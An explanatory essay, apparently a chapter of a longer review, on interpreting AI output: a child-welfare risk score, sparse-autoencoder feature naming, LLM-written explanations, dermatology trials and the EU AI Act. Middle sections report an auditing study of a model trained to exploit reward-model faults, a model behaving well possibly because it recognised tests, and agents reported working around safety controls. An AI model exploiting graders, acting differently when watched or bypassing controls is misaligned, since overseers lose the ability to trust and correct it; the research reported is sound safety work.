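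In *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, the county also cites an estimate that the tool reduced the gap between Black and White removal rates after an investigation from 4.3% to 1.2%. According to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, the American Civil Liberties Union found that the tool led to more investigations of Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents. Both claims about race may be correct, because the first concerns removals and the second concerns investigations. Equal results for Black and White families would not settle whether the higher scores for households with disabled residents rest on acceptable grounds.

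In *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection*, the developers' research centre credits the tool's success partly to human-centred design. This fits poorly with some workers' accounts. They told Kawakami and colleagues that when they questioned a score, the reply usually explained why the score was right, and some had given up sending feedback.

In late October 2026, the county's web page still described the tool as in use and noted that the county had helped other places assess similar ones. According to the page, the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years, but the county's 2024 description refers to removal by a judge. A screener who thinks the score measures harm may find its grounds easier to accept, because a history of contact with the agency could predict removal without making a child less safe.

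## Developers naming the internal features of language models

The Allegheny screeners had to guess which records raised a score, but those records had names, unlike the long lists of numbers a language model uses to compute its answers. Developers may still need to know what led to an answer, for instance whether the model refused a dangerous request because it was dangerous or because it looked like a test. Researchers therefore try to split the numbers into internal features and name each one.

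### Splitting the activity into features

Many neurons, the individual units of a network, are hard to name because they seem to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network has more concepts than neurons, so it has to store them in overlapping sets of neurons. Researchers train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

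Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe its two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the list of numbers at one layer of the language model. The encoder (the first line) multiplies and adds these numbers using weights it has learned, and ReLU turns every negative result into zero. The result, f, is a longer list with one entry for the strength of each feature. The decoder (the second line) uses f to build x̂, a copy of the original list. Training makes a sum like this one as small as possible:

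loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term grows when the copy is poor, and the second grows when many features are active at once. The weight λ sets how much keeping few features active counts compared with making an accurate copy.

In a small example, x is (4, 1) and there are three features. The encoder has learned to compute A as the first number minus 1, B as the second number minus 1, and C as the second number minus the first. This gives 3, 0 and −3, and ReLU turns the −3 into 0, so only A is active. The decoder starts from (1, 1) and adds (1, 0) for each unit of A, which gives (4, 1) again, so one active feature is enough to recover both numbers exactly.

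The autoencoder that Kim and colleagues studied turns 3,584 numbers from Gemma-2-9b, a language model whose weights are public, into 16,384 features. Typically fewer than 1% of an autoencoder's features are active on any one input. In practice, an autoencoder never perfectly reconstructs the original numbers from its features, so some of the model's activity belongs to no feature, and no feature's name describes it.

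### Reading the examples

The training rewards accurate copies and short lists, regardless of what the features mean. To name a feature, a researcher collects passages of text that activate it, with words shaded by how strongly they do so, and guesses what the shaded words have in common. The feature probably has to do with mathematics if those words are "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and with misspellings if they are "freind", "adress" and "recieve".

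Feature 13143 was active on "station", "static" and "Stanford", and seemed to cover every word that begins with *sta* except "state". An expert noticed the exception by reading the feature side by side with feature 13256, which was active only on "state". Anyone who named feature 13143 "words that begin with *sta*" and used it to find such words would miss one of the most common. The expert saw only eight passages for each feature, so the exception is a guess. Running the model on a few sentences containing "state" would test it.

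The same fault would matter more in a feature named "requests about weapons". If a different feature covered one type of weapon, a developer who monitored only the weapons feature would miss requests about that type.

Researchers knew about misleading examples before sparse autoencoders became popular. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. A neuron's top sentences could suggest one simple concept in one collection of texts and a different concept in another. A name based on the first collection fairly described the sentences the researcher had read, but any collection covers only a small part of possible English, so they advised testing names on several collections. Kim and colleagues guard against a related problem by taking examples from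 four levels of activation strength instead of only the strongest.

### Models that write and grade the names

Autoencoders commonly have between 16,384 and 262,144 features. The experts in the *DECODE* study took 45 to 56 seconds to judge whether existing names fitted a feature. At that pace, one person would need more than 200 hours just to judge existing names for the smallest of these autoencoders. Researchers who check features by hand therefore often stop at about a hundred.

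In 2023, a team at OpenAI had a language model name neurons from their examples, and others extended the method to autoencoder features. Language models usually grade the names too. Kim and colleagues used three tests, in which 0.5 is the score for guessing:

- In the detection test, a model reads the name and a mixture of passages, and picks out those that activate the feature.
- In the fuzzing test, it sees passages with some words marked and decides whether these are the words that activated the feature or random ones.
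- The embedding test needs no grader. A program measures whether the name is closer in meaning to passages that activate the feature than to others.

A name that does well on detection but badly on fuzzing probably captures the topic of the passages and misses the particular words.

Kim and colleagues call this arrangement "self-referential" because language models both write the names and judge them. In their own study, Llama 3.1 70B was one of the three models that wrote names and also the only grader. The grades still depend partly on measurements of which passages activate a feature, so a name that is simply wrong should score badly. The tests' comparison passages may be the bigger weakness. They are random, so few of them will be near misses, such as a sentence about a "state", and a name that is too broad can pass. Two models may also read a vague name in the same generous way.

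In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, had AI agents describe neurons in a Qwen model directly, without an autoencoder. Given a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the comparison was again with random text. The team added a harder test, in which the agents used the descriptions to write new passages. These activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This is better evidence because the neuron's response shows whether the description worked, but it doesn't show that the description covers everything else that activates the neuron.

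### Three experts and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues built *DECODE*, a program that brings people back into the process, and tested it with three researchers who had between one and three years of experience in interpretability. For each feature, the program shows example passages, names from three language models, the phrases on which the models agree, and the grades. The expert then sorts the feature into one of five categories. The last column gives each expert's total:

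| Category | What it means | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | 57 / 18 / 42 |
| Well-explained | The names fit the examples | 8,403 / 7,567 / 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | The names leave out a shared surface pattern, such as a prefix | 70 / 1,187 / 820 |
| Missed context | The names leave out a shared topic or tone | 731 / 243 / 590 |
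| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 / 7,369 / 7,613 |

By these counts, only about half of the features had a reliable name. Most of the others had no pattern to name, so better naming would not help with them. But the counts are uncertain, because each expert put only 85 to 106 features into a final category by hand, in about two hours, and a simple classifier trained on those decisions sorted most of the rest. Noisy features made up 18–24% of those sorted by hand but 43–46% of the totals, so the estimate depends heavily on the classifier and on how the program chose features for inspection.

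To check the labels, the researchers wrote reference answers for the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. They scored the labels with a measure that weights all five categories equally, where 1 means perfect agreement with the reference. The three experts' manual labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and 0.62 when pooled. The classifier's labels scored between 0.23 and 0.29. Kim and colleagues accept that the labels are too unreliable for diagnosing individual features, which is in tension with their claim that the system can "efficiently identify and attribute interpretability failures at scale".

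Human judgement helped identify noisy features. When the researchers instead applied fixed cut-offs to the machine grades, they found only 10% of these features and passed 58% as well-explained. The individual experts' results, including the labels spread by their classifiers, found 67–87%. But the experts were also stricter with good names, recognising 55–75% of the well-explained features, compared with 84% for the cut-offs.

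The experts agreed moderately well, with Cohen's kappa between 0.48 and 0.66 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Only 33 features had labels from more than one expert. The experts differed mainly in how much of a pattern they required before calling a feature well-explained instead of noisy. Similarly, the doctors who read risk curves in the German study mostly agreed on what the graphs showed but not on which to keep.

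### Seeing the machine's suggestion first

One of the three experts read the machine's phrases before the example passages. For feature 10361, the phrase was "missing". The expert searched the passages for that idea, found few matches and rejected the names. Looking more closely at a later stage, the expert saw that the passages expressed the idea in other ways, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. The same happened with two more features. The other two experts formed their own guesses from the examples first, and the researchers saw no such reversals from them.

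Kim and colleagues call this anchoring and recommend that such programs make people look at the evidence first. Three reversals by one expert are thin evidence, and the error was unusual because the suggestion led the expert to reject a good name. Accepting a bad name because it came first and sounded right would be more worrying. The reversals could not reveal that error, because only features whose names had been rejected went on to the later stage. The reference answers did cover features whose names the experts had accepted, but a mismatch between an accepted name and the reference answer would not show that anchoring was the cause.

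Anchoring may also have affected the reference answers, because one of the researchers chose them after reading the reasons that another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave for its labels.

A machine's suggestion can also be useful to someone who tests it. Another expert, who could see no pattern in feature 582, considered the machine's suggestion, "careful examination of records", then went back to the passages and found that several did not fit. The machine grades had less influence. Two of the experts mostly ignored them, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgement as a result. One expert wanted to type in new sentences to see whether they activated a feature, which would have answered questions that a fixed set of examples cannot.

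### Looking for a planted objective

Developers name features partly to find out whether a model is safe. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether internal features and other evidence could support such a judgement. Like the known-answer controls in the skin-cancer audits, their test had a correct answer, which they had planted.

Researchers trained a language model to pursue high scores from reward models, the automatic graders used in training, even where the scoring was faulty. The training texts included invented documents about 52 such faults. One supposed fault was that graders gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. The researchers rewarded the model for exploiting some of these faults, and it also exploited others that were described only in the documents.

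Four teams then had up to three days to look for worrying behaviour and its cause, without knowing how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams could inspect the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective.

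Suppose an auditor sees that a feature is active when a model adds chocolate to a soup recipe, and finds that the other passages that activate it are documents about what graders prefer. The auditor has measured only that the same feature is active in both places. The auditor then has to guess that the model adds chocolate to please a grader, and check the guess, perhaps by looking for other behaviour that the documents describe. The auditor has a case for calling the model unsafe only after that check. If the auditor had named the feature "cooking advice" after reading three passages, the auditor would have stopped searching.

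The exercise is good evidence that people with access to a model's internals and training data can find a hidden objective. It is weaker evidence that feature names help, because the successful teams had several advantages over the fourth team. Documents that practically describe the fault are also an unusually helpful clue. The teams also knew they were taking part in an audit, so they had more reason to be suspicious than a developer checking an ordinary model.

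### Internal features in a release assessment

Developers often release a model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists autoencoder features among the "practical tools for investigating model behavior" in its alignment assessment, the part that examines whether the model behaves as its developers intend. In April 2026 the company published a card for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods behind that card, gives feature names such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

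Such names are based on limited measurements. The researchers trained an autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The autoencoder measures how strongly each feature is active at each point in a text, and gradient attribution estimates how much a small change in that feature would change the output. Everything else, including the name, is interpretation. A feature called "security bypass" might be active when the model gets round a restriction, but perhaps also when it reads a warning about a restriction or repairs a faulty one. "Guilt and shame" might describe the texts that activate a feature without showing that the model has any such feeling. Gradient attribution can show that a feature affected the output, but the feature may not have affected it in the way its name suggests.

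A developer can also change the feature and see how the model's behaviour changes. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 an influential example. The model often remarked that it was being tested, so it might have behaved well only for that reason. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and in some cases the model then behaved worse. This is stronger evidence than the feature's name and strength, although suppressing a pattern may also have other effects.

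A more recent card, Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, places "white-box analyses of model internals" in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. Internal readings thus serve mainly as a check on conclusions from behaviour. The card's summary also puts a count next to an interpretation. It reports that the model worked around safety controls or started other agents with permission checks turned off in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, though this count depends on the monitoring having recognised the cases. The summary's further statement that these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, and not at any independent goal, is an interpretation, and people hope internal features will answer questions of this kind.

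In its final verdict, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", and attributes the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. No feature strength or incident count determines where "very low" ends. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) makes this complaint about the next card, published in November. He argues that Anthropic gathers a lot of data but then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a threshold, and that it should specify what result would have counted as crossing the one for biological weapons. He also says that most of the decisions are good, and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low.

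### How much the readings can bear

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, would judge research of this kind by whether it leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose beyond interpretability itself. They ask how precisely the research specifies an action and how well anyone has tested whether it helps. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable. They also cite a benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did.

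They still count Anthropic's analysis of internal activity during a 2025 safety audit among the successes. Their own definition, read strictly, would require evidence of what the company would have done without the analysis. A system card that reports reassuring features alongside reassuring behaviour does not provide that evidence. They also argue that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because alignment concerns what a model is really pursuing. That may be true, and it is a reason to want accurate readings, but it does not show that the present ones are accurate.

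Their standard is also limited, because practical success often, but not always, shows what they expect it to show, that a finding reflects the model and not an artefact of the method. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlighted punctuation whenever its answer was wrong, would have improved decisions without explaining anything. A feature with the wrong name could likewise warn of errors until circumstances changed.

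Two of the leading teams have moved towards practical tests. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their group at Google DeepMind had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where it could measure progress. Earlier that year, the group had reported that autoencoder features were worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests.

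*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of a model's mechanisms, broken down into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way, so reading its written reasoning may reveal less. Another reason is that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

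Lindsey's account makes internal readings more important, while the team is giving less priority to the complete map of features that would have made them easier to trust. Relying on readings without that map is defensible when they give investigators a lead to test, as in the search for the planted objective, but such readings are a poor basis for reassurance. If nobody has named all the features, and many of the names are unreliable, finding no active feature called "deception" is weak evidence that the model was not deceptive.

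Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, thinks the field gave up too early on studying the network directly. On this view, the apparent jumble in early models came mostly from design faults and weak tools, and researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If so, they would not need an autoencoder, with its copying errors. But someone would still have to describe what each neuron does, and Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

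Anthropic is still developing autoencoders. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents a new variant and calls the method "a valuable tool". But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concedes that the outputs of such tools "don't speak for themselves". It introduces a method that trains a model to turn internal activity into ordinary sentences. These are much easier to read than a list of feature numbers, but readers can't tell from a sentence's clarity whether it is faithful to the activity it describes.

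## Letting a machine write the final explanation

Anthropic's method of turning a model's internal activity into sentences automates some of the work that people did in the earlier cases. In 2017, Doran and colleagues proposed automating more of it. Their "truly explainable" system would do the reasoning itself and deliver a finished explanation, so that analysts would not explain the same decision differently.

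Their design feeds the symbols from a comprehensible system into a reasoning engine, a program that uses a knowledge base to deduce how the symbols support the output. The knowledge base stores facts and rules about how the concepts behind the symbols are related. The paper only sketches this design and includes no implementation.

### A valid deduction about a horse

Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "horse" and gives out the symbols "saddle", "hooves" and "mane". The knowledge base contains two rules:

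- An animal that wears a saddle is a riding animal.
- A riding animal with hooves and a mane is a horse.

The engine deduces that the animal in the photograph is a riding animal and therefore a horse. Each step follows from the one before, so the deduction is valid. The second rule, that riding animals are horses, is false because people also ride mules, but someone could correct it.

A better rule would not make the explanation faithful. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) cites an image model that recognised horses by a watermark from the source of the photographs. If the classifier in the example does the same, the deduction shows why the photograph is of a horse but not why the classifier said so. A developer could test this by cropping out the watermark, which would leave the deduction unchanged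 but might change the classifier's answer.

A reasoning engine could therefore stop analysts from disagreeing and still leave them all with the same wrong account of the model.

### What reasoning engines have delivered

Doran also worked on an early trial of the idea, *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* (Sarker, Xie and colleagues, 2017). It used a program that looks for a logical description that fits every example in one group and none in another. The researchers gave the program three photographs of outdoor warehouses and three of indoor ones, a list of the objects in each, and a public knowledge base of about 25,000 terms. It returned ten descriptions, including "contains a window", "contains a road" and "contains no ceiling".

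All ten fitted the six photographs, so a person still had to decide which was a sensible reason. The trial also couldn't show how a neural network recognises warehouses, because it didn't involve one. The researchers used the categories that came with the photographs as if a network had produced them.

Later studies used real networks but mostly tried to label single neurons. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, gave a similar program images that activated a neuron, images that did not, and a hierarchy of about two million categories from Wikipedia. The program scores each possible description by its coverage:

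coverage = (activating images that fit + other images that do not fit) / all images

For example, if "contains a door" fits nine of ten activating images and three of ten others, its coverage is (9 + 7) / 20 = 0.8. The researchers report that their labels compared well with those from GPT-4 and another AI method. Another advantage is that anyone can trace how their program arrived at a label.

A label that fits old images may fail on new ones. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) describes a test that confirms a label only if at least 80% of new images of the concept activate the neuron. A neuron that responds to almost everything would also pass, so the researchers add a statistical test.

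In a 2026 study of agricultural images, Dalal and colleagues tested 48,013 links between a neuron and a visual property, such as a type of texture, and only 27.4% held up on new images. The share was 40.2% in the networks' middle layers but 12.0% in the deep layers, which are closer to the final answer. The share did not rise with the networks' reliance on the background of a picture. The image set with the lowest share, 19.2%, was one of cassava pictures where that reliance was strong.

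This research has produced labels that are useful because other people can test them. But knowing what a neuron responds to is far from enough to explain why the network gave a particular answer.

### Stories from attributions

Language models can write a finished explanation without formal logic. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to turn attributions and counterfactuals into short stories. For a "SHAPstory", the prompt contained a description of the data, an explanation of how SHAP works, the prediction being explained, and the value and attribution of every factor. GPT-4 had to write a plausible, fluent story of no more than eight sentences about the most important factors.

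A "CFstory" explains why a classifier got a picture wrong. In one example, a classifier labelled a lighthouse as a missile, but its output changed when the researchers blurred a cloud. GPT-4 suggested that the cloud might look like the trail of a missile launch. The blurring is evidence that the cloud affected the classification, but GPT-4's explanation of why is a guess. GPT-4 did the second step of post-processing, forming a hypothesis, with no more information about the classifier than a human reader of the same counterfactual would have.

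In a survey of 66 members of the public, respondents found SHAPstories convincing in 93.2% of cases. The figure was 77.8% among 36 data scientists. Only 38.9% of the data scientists felt that the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 83.3% said they would probably use the stories to explain predictions to a general audience.

The stories also helped people understand the attributions. Another 68 people had to choose the best one-sentence summary of a credit assessment, and 83.8% chose correctly with a story, compared with 33.8% with a SHAP chart. They also did better with stories when asked how a change in two factors would affect the decision (64.7% compared with 48.5%). But people can't work that out from attributions alone, as with the loan applicant's −14, so some correct answers may have come from common sense about credit.

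Readers also found stories convincing when there was no evidence behind them. When 82 people compared GPT-4's stories about misclassified pictures with their own, they rated GPT-4's at least as good in 75.4% of ratings. They still did so in 66.8% of ratings when GPT-4 had not received the counterfactual and so had no evidence of what had influenced the classifier. People spent an average of 68 seconds writing their own story and five seconds judging GPT-4's, which is hardly enough time to check it.

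Martens and colleagues checked whether the stories mentioned the counterfactual. GPT-4's always did, compared with 79.7% of those people wrote. This shows that GPT-4 used the evidence, but not that its guess about the missile trail was right. GPT-4 also made copying mistakes. In the paper's example of a SHAPstory, a refused loan applicant lives in "their own house", but the table of inputs lists the applicant as a renter.

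A simple program could catch that mistake by comparing the story with the table, but it could not check the reasons the story adds. Five of the data scientists objected that the stories went beyond the facts. A second language model could judge whether the added reasons sound right, but this would bring back the problem of models grading their own feature names.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, a 2026 study of fake-review detection, describes a dilemma between faithful explanations that nobody can use and readable stories that have little connection to what the model did. SHAPstories seem to fall in between because they start from real attributions.

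### Four explanations of a skin photograph

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether written explanations help people make decisions in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They recruited 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors, who each diagnosed 12 photographs of skin with help from a classifier. One group saw only the classifier's diagnosis and its confidence. The others saw a heat map, similar pictures with the same diagnosis, or a short explanation written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Some participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's first.

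GPT-4V had no part in the diagnosis. Its prompt contained the photograph, the classifier's label, and an instruction to give only the reasons for that diagnosis. It had no information about how the classifier had reached the label, so its text was an argument for the classifier's diagnosis rather than an account of how the classifier made it.

The public had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The AI was right about ten of each person's 12 photographs, and its help raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The effect in percentage points depended on the explanation:

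| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations came out best overall only because the AI was usually right. If it is right in a share p of cases, the expected change is

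change = 13.4p − 21.1(1 − p)

This gives about +7.7 when p is 10/12 and about −3.9 when p is one half, so in the second case people would do better without the AI. The break-even point is about 61%, assuming the two effects stay the same for a less accurate classifier. The calculation also counts all errors equally, although missing a melanoma is far more dangerous than a false alarm.

Written explanations helped people more than the diagnosis alone when the AI was right and hurt them more when it was wrong, but neither difference was statistically significant. The contrast between the two effects was significant (p = 0.032), which is reasonable evidence that the written explanations made people follow the AI more.

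The public also seems to have paid little attention to the quality of the texts. Three dermatologists rated the explanations, and when the AI was right, even poorly rated texts improved accuracy more than poorly rated heat maps or similar pictures. When the AI was wrong, the texts rarely included made-up signs of disease but often cited ambiguous ones. In one case, the classifier labeled an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, so a reader without medical training had little reason to doubt the text.

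The experiments ran between March and September 2024 and used GPT-4V, which is now an old model. A newer model might describe skin more accurately, but it might also generate a more persuasive explanation for a wrong label if the prompt only allowed explanations that support the label. A prompt that lets the language model reject the classifier's label would be worth testing.

### Were the doctors resilient?

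The doctors had the harder task of entering their top three diagnoses from a photograph alone, with possible answers including Lyme disease and eczema. Without help, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by at most about two points, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors' expertise protects them from wrong advice.

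This conclusion is much less secure because the doctors' accuracy started low and could not fall far. Wrong advice lowered the public's accuracy by 14.6 to 21.1 points, or roughly 21% to 30% of its starting level. A proportional drop from the doctors' starting accuracy of 11.5% would be only 2.4 to 3.5 points, which would be hard to detect among 153 doctors who each saw two or three wrong predictions.

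Accuracy scores also don't reflect some of the harm. A doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but the score stays at zero. Counting how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong answer would be a better measure of this harm.

The comparison with 320 medical students is more helpful because they did the same task. The researchers called people "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. Deference was 6.7 percentage points more common among students than doctors (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0), and less common among people with more expertise in skin disease.

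But this measure doesn't distinguish deference from lack of knowledge. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 69% chance of getting all three such cases wrong, or 78% for two cases. Most such doctors would therefore count as deferential. Students may do so more often simply because they know less. The comparison only weakly supports the idea that expertise protects people.

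Among doctors who read written explanations, the share who were deferential was also 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's answer first. Each of the eight experimental groups had about 19 doctors, so this difference amounts to roughly four people. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy for the doctors or the public. It still seems sensible for doctors to make their own diagnosis first, particularly since one of the *DECODE* experts made a mistake after reading the machine's suggestions before the evidence.

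One benefit of the written explanations was that doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. These doctors' accuracy rose by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for those who saw just the AI's diagnosis and confidence, but this difference could be due to chance.

### Explanations that match what experts know

Expertise can also make people too trusting when an explanation agrees with what they already know. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 doctors and 22 computer-science students to rate, from −2 to 2, whether they would recommend various image classifiers. The researchers told participants that every classifier was 97% accurate, and showed them highlighted areas on each image and a score for the explanation's faithfulness. The highlights and scores were invented, so an explanation could highlight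 the right place but score very low, or highlight the wrong place but score very high.

Doctors rated chest X-ray classifiers higher when the explanation highlighted the medically relevant place, by 1.81 points when the faithfulness score was high and by 1.11 points when it was low. The faithfulness score mattered less. A high score raised ratings by 0.82 points when the highlights were in the right place and by 0.11 when they were not, and neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. One doctor wrote that the heat map was more important than "any F value stats".

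Doctors can reasonably care where the highlights are, but they should look at the faithfulness score first, because an unfaithful heat map that highlights the right place is no evidence that the classifier uses that place. Students who had just learned to tell male butterflies from female ones focused on the location of the highlights in much the same way.

Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but only one of the four comparisons supporting this, the one on butterflies, was significant. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) repeat the conclusion in *Transparent AI* without that qualification. Still, they make a sound recommendation that organisations train users, including experts, to evaluate faithfulness and recognise when an explanation may be misleading.

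A reasoning engine with a medical knowledge base, or a language model trained on many medical texts, will explain a classifier's decision with reasons that fit medical knowledge, even if the classifier relied on something else. Experts may find these reasons convincing because they would have given the same ones.

### Rationalization or idealization

Critics such as Rudin and Babic regard after-the-fact explanations as rationalizations. These explanations work differently from the model and do not always match its outputs, so on this view they cannot provide real understanding.

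One reply is that scientific models also misrepresent what they describe. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas to its amount. It falsely treats molecules as taking up no space and not attracting one another. But people who learn the law understand gases better, because it is simple, leaves out things that make little difference under ordinary conditions, and shows a real pattern. LIME's simplified version of a classifier could help people in the same way. Doran and colleagues also thought that a complete explanation might not be desirable.

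The reply refutes the claim that no after-the-fact explanation can provide understanding, but each explanation still needs to be shown to be trustworthy. Scientists rely on the gas law because it makes good predictions and they know where it fails. An explanation of a classifier should likewise predict what the classifier will do when the input changes. LIME can meet this standard because it is built from the classifier's outputs on altered inputs. GPT-4V's text about the mole was not built this way, but a developer could test it by altering the photograph so that the mole's two halves match and checking whether the classifier's melanoma score falls.

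Good predictions don't always make an explanation adequate either. The misleading explanations of the bail model matched nearly all its predictions but could leave out race and gender. An idealization helps when it leaves out what doesn't matter for the reader's purpose, but the law students needed to know about race and gender.

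## Laws that require people to interpret AI output

Some laws already depend on people being able to understand an AI system's output. Along with other safeguards, the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of certain systems to enable users to interpret the output correctly. In the United States, some medical software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if a health professional can review the basis for its recommendations.

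### Three articles of the AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which include many used in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The Act distinguishes the provider, usually the company that makes a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Three articles deal with interpretation, and the European Commission publishes their current text on the pages *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 86*.

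Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The maker must also supply clear instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and the technical measures that help people interpret the output. Some of the most useful information is required only in some cases. The maker has to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and its performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate".

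Article 14 requires the maker to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limitations, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override the output, stop the system and "remain aware" of automation bias. The maker can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take.

Article 14 requires makers to enable correct interpretation "as appropriate and proportionate", so a maker doesn't automatically break the law when a doctor misreads the screen. The article is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, a requirement that doesn't apply to a doctor reading a risk score.

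Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring. A refused loan applicant could therefore ask the bank for an explanation, but a loan officer who had misread the −14 for time at the current address would pass that mistake on to the applicant.

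The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) discusses the danger that a right to explanation could lead the law to permit poor automated decisions as long as people received some explanation, even one they could not use to contest the outcome.

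### Later dates and missing guidance

In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

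The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) gave consumers that same date. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet.

In May 2026 there was still no official guidance on what correct interpretation requires. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on Articles 13 and 14, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers only which systems are high-risk. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) says that guidance on the duties themselves was to follow.

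Technical standards could fill the gap, because the law will presume that makers who follow them comply with it. In May, Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) noted that three standards, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, were out for public comment and that most of the others were still being prepared. In late November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards were being written.

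The duties for medical devices may also shrink. The European Commission can limit Articles 13 and 14 where product law already protects people at least as well, and has until August 2027 to specify those cases. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also change the list of product laws in Annex I as part of a revision of the medical-device rules.

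### The American independent-review test

The American rule comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

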